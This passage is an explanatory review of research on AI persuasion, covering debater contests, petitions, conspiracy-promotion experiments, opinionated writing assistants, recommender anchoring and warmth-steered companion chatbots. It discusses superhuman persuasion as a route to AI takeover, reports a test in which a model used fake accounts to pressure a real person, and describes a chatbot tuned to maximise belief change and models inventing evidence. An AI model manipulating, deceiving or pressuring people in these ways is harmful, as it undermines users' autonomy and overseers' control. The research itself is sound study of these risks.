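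The researchers tried hard to recruit skilled human persuaders and help them perform well. They ran a three-week tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

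| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models led on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

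Coaching did not help the debaters much. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and reread their old conversations with a note of how far each had moved opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could be due to chance.

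Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The platform may have exaggerated the difference in speed. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled pasting and stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with paragraphs ready to paste would be faster. All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of them.

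### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment used money because participants give up nothing by moving a slider. They received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

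In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the study overstates this result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. This is a fair objection to any prediction about fundraising, but it doesn't change the comparison with the canvassers, who asked for the same small sums.

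Signing a petition under one's own name is a more public act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted as signing, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on AISI's research, gives the larger increase as a rise from about 21% to about 40%.

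Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a strategy increased support for a petition and how much it increased signing. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. A strategy that let the AI combine all the techniques gained 23.7 points. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because all eight strategies increased signing by similar amounts, which left little variation to correlate.

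The gain in signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who did not. Much of the rise in signatures from 21% to 40% therefore seems to have come from people acting on a view they already held.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports earlier experiments that measured the possible sources of this ability separately. The experiments tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. The table shows how many points each change added to a model's effect on opinion.

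| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Picking each reply with a program that predicts persuasion | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with the version of March 2025 | 3.5 |
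| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in post-training, the training that a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so nobody outside the company knows which part of the training made the newer version more persuasive.

For their own post-training, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers thus deliberately built in an incentive to influence people, which recommender systems may acquire by accident. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop moved opinion by about nine points instead of six, making it as persuasive as the August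 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wanted a persuasive chatbot would not need a large laboratory's resources.

Most of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them state more facts, or claims that sounded factual. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Old techniques such as moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, worked less well than simply instructing the model to be persuasive.

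The contest with the debaters fits this account fairly well. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. The debaters must have made fewer than five, since coaching raised their number by 1.6, or 54%, but they tied with the slowed-down AI. Something besides the number of claims evidently helps skilled humans.

Personalisation added very little, never more than one point, despite the fears that followed Cambridge Analytica. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and others also used details such as age and political party. Tailoring may still matter, because even a model without this information could read what the person wrote and respond to it. The study also didn't test a system with access to months of someone's private messages.

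The more persuasive models were less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. More likely, a model that tries to produce a great many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones.

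People are poor at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, counts influence as manipulation only if it deceives people instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. By that standard, a chatbot that makes a true and relevant argument does not manipulate anyone. But 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to inspect the reasons. Klenk's indifference view is stricter, because it counts a program as manipulative if it picks each reply only to change someone's belief, regardless of whether the reply reveals good reasons, even when everything it tells them is true.

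### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them, as one might hope because the truth has more evidence behind it. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

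The table shows the change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the truth was not clearly more persuasive than falsehood on average, but it more often changed people's minds by a large amount. With the safeguards removed, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model complied with instructions to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

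A simple instruction to be truthful worked much better. It reduced the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by making true statements that presented suggestive facts without their context. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time will miss this technique, which is called paltering.

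Costello and colleagues then tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists being used this way, but the other three developers had not.

The damage was also reversible. After the conversations that promoted a theory, a second chatbot told participants that they had been misled and corrected the false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. However, this correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims they had just heard. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get a similar correction.

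Participants were more careful about what they would tell others. In the last experiment, they drafted a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points, whereas hearing the case for it had little effect on sharing. A chatbot may therefore be able to make people more inclined to believe something without getting them to spread it.

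### Little sign of it outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked in elections and on social media for signs that political campaigns and intelligence agencies were using AI models effectively to persuade people, and found almost none. These groups ought to be doing so if the models can beat champion debaters.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. They also did worse than the polls had predicted, by about four points in key races, whereas successful late persuasion should have made them do better. This is a weak test because the models did best in conversations rather than advertisements, and other influences on the election could easily hide a one-point swing towards the Republicans.

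Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative, because they come from chatbots that tried to talk to voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied talked for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters contacted, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations.

Foreign propaganda that uses AI has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many campaigns had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, OpenAI can only report on the campaigns it catches, and these may be the clumsier ones.

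The usual explanation is that people's attention is hard to get. Simon says reaching people is harder than persuading them. In the experiments, researchers paid participants to read what the AI wrote. According to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu about a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would help a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

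Tadepalli also thinks that participants in experiments trust the AI by default, whereas people online are suspicious of strangers. The evidence on this is mixed. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. But *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model and only some were told so. Those who thought they were talking to a human argued back more and changed their minds less. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in arguing with it, which leaves them more open to what it tells them. Knowing that the persuader is a machine may therefore offer little protection.

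Opponents can also respond, and Costello and colleagues' experiments show that a second, corrective conversation can thoroughly undo the first. In an election, both sides can buy the same models, so their efforts might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the companies that supply the models, which could decide what positions their models argue for.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, observes that people in industries that depend on persuasion use language models about as much as other office workers do, and much less than programmers. Linch takes this as a sign that the models are less useful for real persuasion than the experiments suggest. It could equally mean that adoption is slow because sales and campaign teams haven't yet worked out how to use the models, in which case their modest use in 2026 would be weak evidence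 of what to expect in 2028.

Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the researchers' accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where paid raters judged arguments of the same kind. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this dishonesty makes the study more realistic, because anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would lie too.

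The Zurich researchers abandoned the study after an outcry, and the university said it would not publish the findings, so outsiders can't check the ranking. If the ranking is right, AI can persuade people who aren't in a laboratory or paid to listen. But everyone who posts on that forum is asking for an argument, so the study doesn't show whether AI can persuade people who aren't already willing to pay attention.

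Some successful deceptions never show up in opinion polls. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies.

Outsiders such as campaigns have to interrupt people to get their attention. Hundreds of millions of people already come to popular chatbots every week, some with questions about politics, so the companies behind those chatbots don't need to interrupt anyone. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out cases like an AI that controls what a platform recommends. The failure of campaign texts is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot's owner could do, or what the chatbot could do if its training had given it an aim of its own.

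### Changing a belief and changing a lasting preference

Most of these trials measured agreement with a policy or belief in a theory. Suppose Ruth opposes a tax on sugary drinks until a chatbot tells her that it would halve tooth decay in children. She now supports the tax, so one of her preferences has changed. But she wanted children to have healthy teeth all along, and the chatbot changed only her belief about what the tax would do. If she learns that the figure was invented, she can go back to opposing the tax.

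Her loss of interest in the piano doesn't rest on any such claim. The policy trials don't show which of these two kinds of change occurred. Researchers could test this by retracting the chatbot's claims afterwards and checking whether people's support for the policy disappeared too. Costello and colleagues did this for beliefs, and belief fell sharply. Nobody in these studies tried it with preferences.

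The effects also fade. In the *Science* experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers who ran the contest with the debaters went back to 2,782 of their participants, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable lasting effect on generosity. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no more of it away than one would expect by chance.

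A lasting effect of 1.9 points from a 15-minute chat is still notable. That the effect lasted also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect could matter a great deal if it accumulated over hundreds of conversations, but it might just as well level off after the second. None of the trials tested repeated persuasion over months, let alone by a chatbot that the person had grown fond of.

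### The case for persuasion beyond the best humans

Linch's December essay, also for Forethought, argues that this is one of the most important AI abilities to worry about. The argument has five steps:

1. AI persuasion is already within the human range.
2. It could greatly exceed the best humans, and has a reasonable chance of doing so soon.
3. Such an ability would be central to many of the earliest and likeliest ways for AI to take control from humans.
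4. Even without a takeover, it could be catastrophic, by spreading false beliefs or by entrenching preferences that people would not have reached through better reflection.
5. People should do much more to prevent or counteract it.

Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include changing someone's emotions, identity or focus of attention. "Superhuman" means substantially better than, say, Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. It doesn't mean hypnosis or arguments that nobody can resist.

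The experiments support the claim about present ability, and for short text conversations they support a stronger one. Linch estimates that AI's persuasive ability falls between that of experts and the best humans in the laboratory, but between that of the average person and professionals in the real world. The real-world estimate is a judgement based mostly on how little has happened outside the laboratory. None of the trials tested anything like negotiating a treaty or founding a movement.

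It is much less certain that AI can become far more persuasive than the best humans. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* argues that persuasion can improve well beyond human levels, because some strategies work only after extensive refinement on similar people. No human has the data or time for this, but an AI could learn from millions of conversations. The reward model in the *Science* study was a modest, successful version of this idea. However, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that advertisers, campaigners and governments have spent a long time refining persuasion, so language models might not improve on the best messages humans already produce.

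The contest with the debaters gives some support to the doubters. The AI was no more persuasive than the humans when it wrote at human speed, so its lead came from volume, which has a limit. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained about four points. If the next four points took another tripling, as the pattern in the data suggests, the AI would have to write nearly 6,000 words in 14 minutes, which is faster than most people read. Larger models seem unlikely to change this quickly, because each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.6 points.

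But this limit applies to a single conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI that could work on a person, her close allies and nearly all the information she sees at the same time. No human persuader can do that. This seems the better argument for superhuman influence because it doesn't require the AI to argue better than a champion debater, but no experiment supports it.

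The argument linking persuasion to takeover assumes that an AI without much physical power would need people to act for it. Models can at least try to get people to do so without being prompted. In a July 2026 cyber-security test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model used fake accounts to pressure a real person. After a November report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do AI research without human help. An AI that could do such research might have other ways to gain power, although it might still need to persuade someone to let it continue.

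The harms that don't involve a takeover affect either people's beliefs or their preferences. The conspiracy experiments show that current models can spread false beliefs and that correcting them promptly works, but not whether anyone will make the correction. *Powerful misaligned AIs* argues that the truth probably won't win out, because people seldom change their minds when the trusted people around them all believe something. The trials offer almost no evidence on whether AI systems could entrench preferences. The effects faded after a few months, which counts slightly against the worry, but a system that entrenched a preference would presumably keep reinforcing it.

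Two measures make sense even if AI never gets much more persuasive than it is now. Developers can tell a model to argue truthfully, which takes almost no effort, and they can make refusal the normal response, as GPT-5.2's developer did. These measures protect people only from models whose developers adopt them, though, and the small Llama model that caught up with GPT-4o can run on anyone's laptop. Linch goes further and now leans towards thinking that pausing AI development is a higher priority than work on persuasion, but that conclusion depends on the more speculative steps in the argument.

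## Writing suggestions and ratings that alter opinion and taste

The chatbots in those trials used arguments to persuade people, but an AI can also change someone's judgement without an argument. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more happy or more sad. They then saw an AI's answer, without any reasons, and could change their own. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about a third of the time.

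These people knew they were getting a second opinion, and taking one can be sensible. Writing assistants and recommender systems can influence people in a similar way, but less openly. A writing assistant suggests the next words of a person's sentence, and a recommender may show her a prediction of how much she will like a film before she has seen it.

### Finishing other people's sentences

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that a writing assistant can change opinions on a public issue. In the study, 1,506 Americans replied to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept the suggested words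 with the tab key or keep typing. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society; in the other, that it is bad.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a matching effect in the other direction. Laziness explains some of this, since paid participants want to finish quickly. But participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect on the text was still about half as large among people who took four to six minutes as among those who rushed.

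The assistants changed what people thought as well as what they wrote. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion almost as far the other way.

Only 10% of participants who agreed with their assistant, and 30% of those who didn't, noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. Between 20 and 34% thought the assistant had affected their argument. The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, and even these answers differed slightly between the groups, possibly because some people misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one.

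Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers avoided this problem in a later study in *Science Advances* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments. In one, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the AI assistant moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote unaided did not change. Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers' attitudes, even when they're watching for bias* (2026), adds that the assistant leaned liberal on two of the topics and conservative on the other two, so the effect wasn't confined to one side of politics.

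These suggestions contained arguments. One, reproduced in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, continued a sentence about the death penalty by saying that it violates the Eighth Amendment. People might have changed their minds simply because they had read new reasons. The other experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, checked this by giving one group a list of the assistant's arguments to read before writing. Reading the list changed opinions less than using the assistant, which moved them by almost half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. Arguments seem to be more persuasive when people meet them in the middle of their own sentences.

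About 30% of the people who had an assistant accepted none of its words, and according to Dolan their opinions shifted too. This result is weaker than the others because these people chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the unaided writers to begin with.

### How a rejected suggestion can still have an effect

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then played each session back and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. The suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what to say, so they began asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought. One complained, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wrote rebuttals,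 so the assistant still influenced which points the essay covered.

The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything the assistant suggested, although they had no control over which ideas it suggested.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. Part of this association must come from people's writing shaping the suggestions, since an assistant that continues a sentence about addiction will probably mention addiction. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing evidence that the assistant influenced what people wrote about. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with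 no assistant, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connections across the world.

This doesn't explain why opinions changed along with the essays. Williams-Ceci mentions that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. The suggested points may also come to mind more easily when people answer the survey's opinion questions. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

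### Why warnings failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion, although the researchers had expected people to resist the influence if they knew about it.

Warnings do work in some settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students and other participants classified images of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. They then classified more samples alone. Those who had been warned about AI errors were less likely to pick up the AI's bias, but they still made more errors than people who had never had its help.

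The difference may be that people could find the right answer in the tissue task just by looking at whether a sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. Someone writing about the death penalty can't check her opinion this way. Even if she is warned that the assistant is biased, she doesn't learn which of her reasons came from it or what she would have thought of otherwise. The corrections that worked in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments dealt with specific false claims.

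These failed warnings are a problem for the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. A writer who knows which way her assistant is biased is in much the same position as Zaire with her baby advertisements. One could reply that although she knows about the bias, its effect on her is still hidden.

The co-writing experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts might fade as quickly as those in the persuasion trials.

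### Ratings that change the verdict

Taste might seem harder to influence than opinion, because people presumably know whether they enjoyed a television programme they have just watched. *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested whether a recommender's ratings can influence taste. Participants rated 105 shows and later watched an episode of one. Before watching, they saw a made-up rating of either 4.5 or 1.5, which was presented as the recommender's prediction of their own rating.

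After seeing the made-up number, people gave ratings closer to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the group's report on three laboratory experiments, found that the effect was roughly proportional to how far the researchers had distorted the prediction. It also depended on how reliable the recommender seemed, so people weren't just repeating any number they had in mind.

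It is less clear whether the number changed how much they enjoyed the programme or only how they answered the question. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, the same researchers found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, though no design removed it. Part of the effect came from the prediction and the answer being on matching scales, which looks more like a distortion in reporting than a change of taste. The rest could be a real change in enjoyment, much as wine may taste better to someone who knows it was expensive.

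Even a distortion in what people report matters if the recommender learns from their reports. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* (2022) uses the term "preference pollution" for this contamination of the ratings that systems treat as the truth about their users. Suppose Ruth would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and seeing one moves her rating a fifth of the way towards it. If the app predicts 4.5, she gives the film 3.3. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the app records an error of only 1.2.

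If the app then predicts 3.3 for the next film of the same quality, she will give it 3.06, and the distortion soon disappears. But a shop might add 1.5 stars to every prediction to sell more films. Her ratings would then settle at about 3.4, and the shop's data would overstate how much she likes these films. On these assumptions, anchoring distorts the data permanently only if something keeps pushing the predictions away from her real taste.

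### Are people becoming more alike?

If millions of people use the same few assistants, they could come to write more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects connected with their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles, and saved them less effort than they saved the Americans.

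A much larger experiment compared how writers come across to readers with and without AI help. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. The AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike to them than the unaided ones on 22 of 29 attributes, such as confidence and clarity.

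This happened partly because the AI changed weak writing most. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points on a 100-point scale, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Some convergence is welcome, as when everyone learns to spell. But the AI versions also made writers seem more politically extreme, which most of them said they would not want.

Writers used the text anyway, editing the AI's version only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they felt it reflected their opinion better. Most preferred the AI's paragraph even when the model was given only a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly they agreed with the proposal. That number didn't include their reasons, so some writers must have been approving reasons the model had supplied, though the AI's version could still be more accurate for someone who struggles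 to put her thoughts into words.

Röttger and colleagues also trained a program to choose versions that stayed closer to the writer's position. The program reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the AI's text less often. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval would therefore have a reason to leave the distortion in.

Writing assistants make their users more alike only if the assistants have similar tendencies. In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants moved their users' opinions apart because they argued for opposite positions. The three models in the British experiment had similar tendencies. They differed somewhat in how strongly they changed a writer's image, but never significantly pushed it in opposite directions.

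MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, based on research in the music industry, concludes that recommendations shape what people like as well as reflecting it. This could widen what people listen to, narrow it, or do both at once. If Ruth listens only to Chopin and her brother only to folk songs, a service that introduces them to the same pop singer widens each person's range but also makes their tastes more alike.

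The earlier evidence on recommenders is also mixed. Pinterest slightly increased the share of users with more than one kind of interest, whereas Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender drove its simulated users to a single taste. Pinterest's result has the advantage of coming from real people, but it doesn't show whether they were all acquiring the same new interests.

### When a score replaces a value

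In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change than anchoring. His example is a couple, John and Shelley, who went on a long European holiday with friends and kept cancelling dinners and operas because they hadn't walked enough steps that day. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but their fitness trackers gave them a clear number for steps and they had no such number for friendship.

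Nguyen defines value capture as a process that starts with a person whose values are rich and subtle, or who is still working them out. Her surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version, exactly as given, comes to dominate how she thinks and decides in that part of her life. This counts as value capture even if she adopts the number willingly, but not if she uses it as a tool, checks now and then whether it is serving what she cares about, and drops it if it isn't.

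The rating experiments don't show value capture. Someone who gives a programme 3.3 stars instead of 3 still wants to watch something good, and is only slightly worse at reporting whether she did. She would be captured if she began choosing programmes by their scores and stopped asking herself whether she enjoyed them. Nguyen thinks people captured in this way can still sincerely describe their values as they did before. The co-writing experiments fit the definition even less, because the assistants offered opinions and reasons, not a score.

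Nguyen's best evidence comes from American law schools. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, students used to choose between schools with very different missions, which made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. After the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, most students tried to get into the highest-ranked one. The effect lasted for years and shaped a major decision, so it can't be anchoring. But employers care about the rankings too, and a student who follows them for that reason has not been captured. Nguyen accepts this for some students and relies on Espeland and Sauder's finding that most seemed to care about the rank itself. That finding is hard to establish from what applicants write online.

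An experiment could separate anchoring from value capture by removing the rating. If the rating only anchored people's judgment, they should judge the next film much as they would have before they saw ratings. People whose values had been captured would look for another score or struggle to say what they wanted to watch.

### A taste of one's own

Mor Naaman, a senior researcher on the co-writing studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed" of the idea is his. This is sensible advice for an essay, but a taste can be a person's own even if it started with someone else. Ruth's love of the piano began with parents who made her practise, and she would have hardly any tastes of her own if they all had to start with her.

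Nguyen's account handles this better. People get their first values from parents, teachers and friends, and make them their own by adjusting them to their personality and experience. The problem with value capture is that people stop adjusting their values and take them "off the rack". On this view, Ruth's taste is hers if years of playing have changed what she listens for and could still change it.

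By that standard, a writing suggestion can become someone's own idea. Several people interviewed by Bhat and colleagues added personal examples to the assistant's suggestions, but they usually kept its framing. In the British experiment, participants left most of the AI paragraphs unedited.

A human teacher may also work towards a measure, such as exam results, but she can notice when a pupil is moved by a piece that isn't on the syllabus. A system trained on minutes of listening may adapt to Ruth more closely than any teacher could, but only in ways that affect how long she listens. If a slow movement affects her so much that she turns off the app and sits in silence, the system records a short session. Its designers could choose a better measure, but it would still have to be something they can count for millions of users. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that such measures usually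 serve some outside interest (Ohio State University, *Department Colloquium Professor C. Thi Nguyen*).

A good teacher also gives her pupil the means to disagree with her, by pointing to things in the music so that the pupil can listen again and decide the teacher is wrong. People often can't fully explain why they like something, but a teacher can still show them what to listen for. A predicted rating of 4.5 doesn't show Ruth what to look for in a film. It also shifts the judgement she would need to disagree with it, which makes anchoring more troubling than the size of the effect suggests. An app could avoid much of this by recommending a film without showing a number, and asking Ruth for her opinion before showing her anyone else's.

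## Companion chatbots and attachment

People can also become attached to an AI system, caring about it and missing it when it is gone. Replika, Character.AI and similar services offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and have attracted hundreds of millions of users. Some people become attached to ordinary assistants. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, describes a woman, called Vera in the article, who started using AI for small jobs such as working out the calories in her dogs' food. She is now in a romantic relationship with a customised version of Claude that she calls Teddy. She said she hadn't been looking for a companion and that "it just kind of happened".

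A survey of Vera's opinions might have missed this change. Her story doesn't show whether the chatbot's manner caused the attachment, since she might have grown fond of anything that answered her every day. To find out, researchers would have to vary a chatbot's warmth and keep everything else the same.

### Turning the warmth up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came close to doing this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, talked about experiences it could not have had and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and behaved like a tool.

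Kirk and colleagues made these versions with a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations, because users can persuade a model to abandon written instructions. When simulated users asked instructed models halfway through a conversation to change their manner, the models' warmth scores moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the later layers use to choose the next word. The researchers put together about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. They then trained a single list of numbers, $v$, so that adding it to the activations at one layer made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. During a conversation, the steered model uses

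$$h'=h+\lambda v$$

where $h$ is the original activations and $\lambda$ is the dose. The five versions had doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. With this method, requests for a different manner moved the warmth score by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector probably changed more than warmth. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so some of the apparent effect of warmth could be due to sycophancy.

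The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Average lead of the warm versions | Change over the month |
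|---|---|---|
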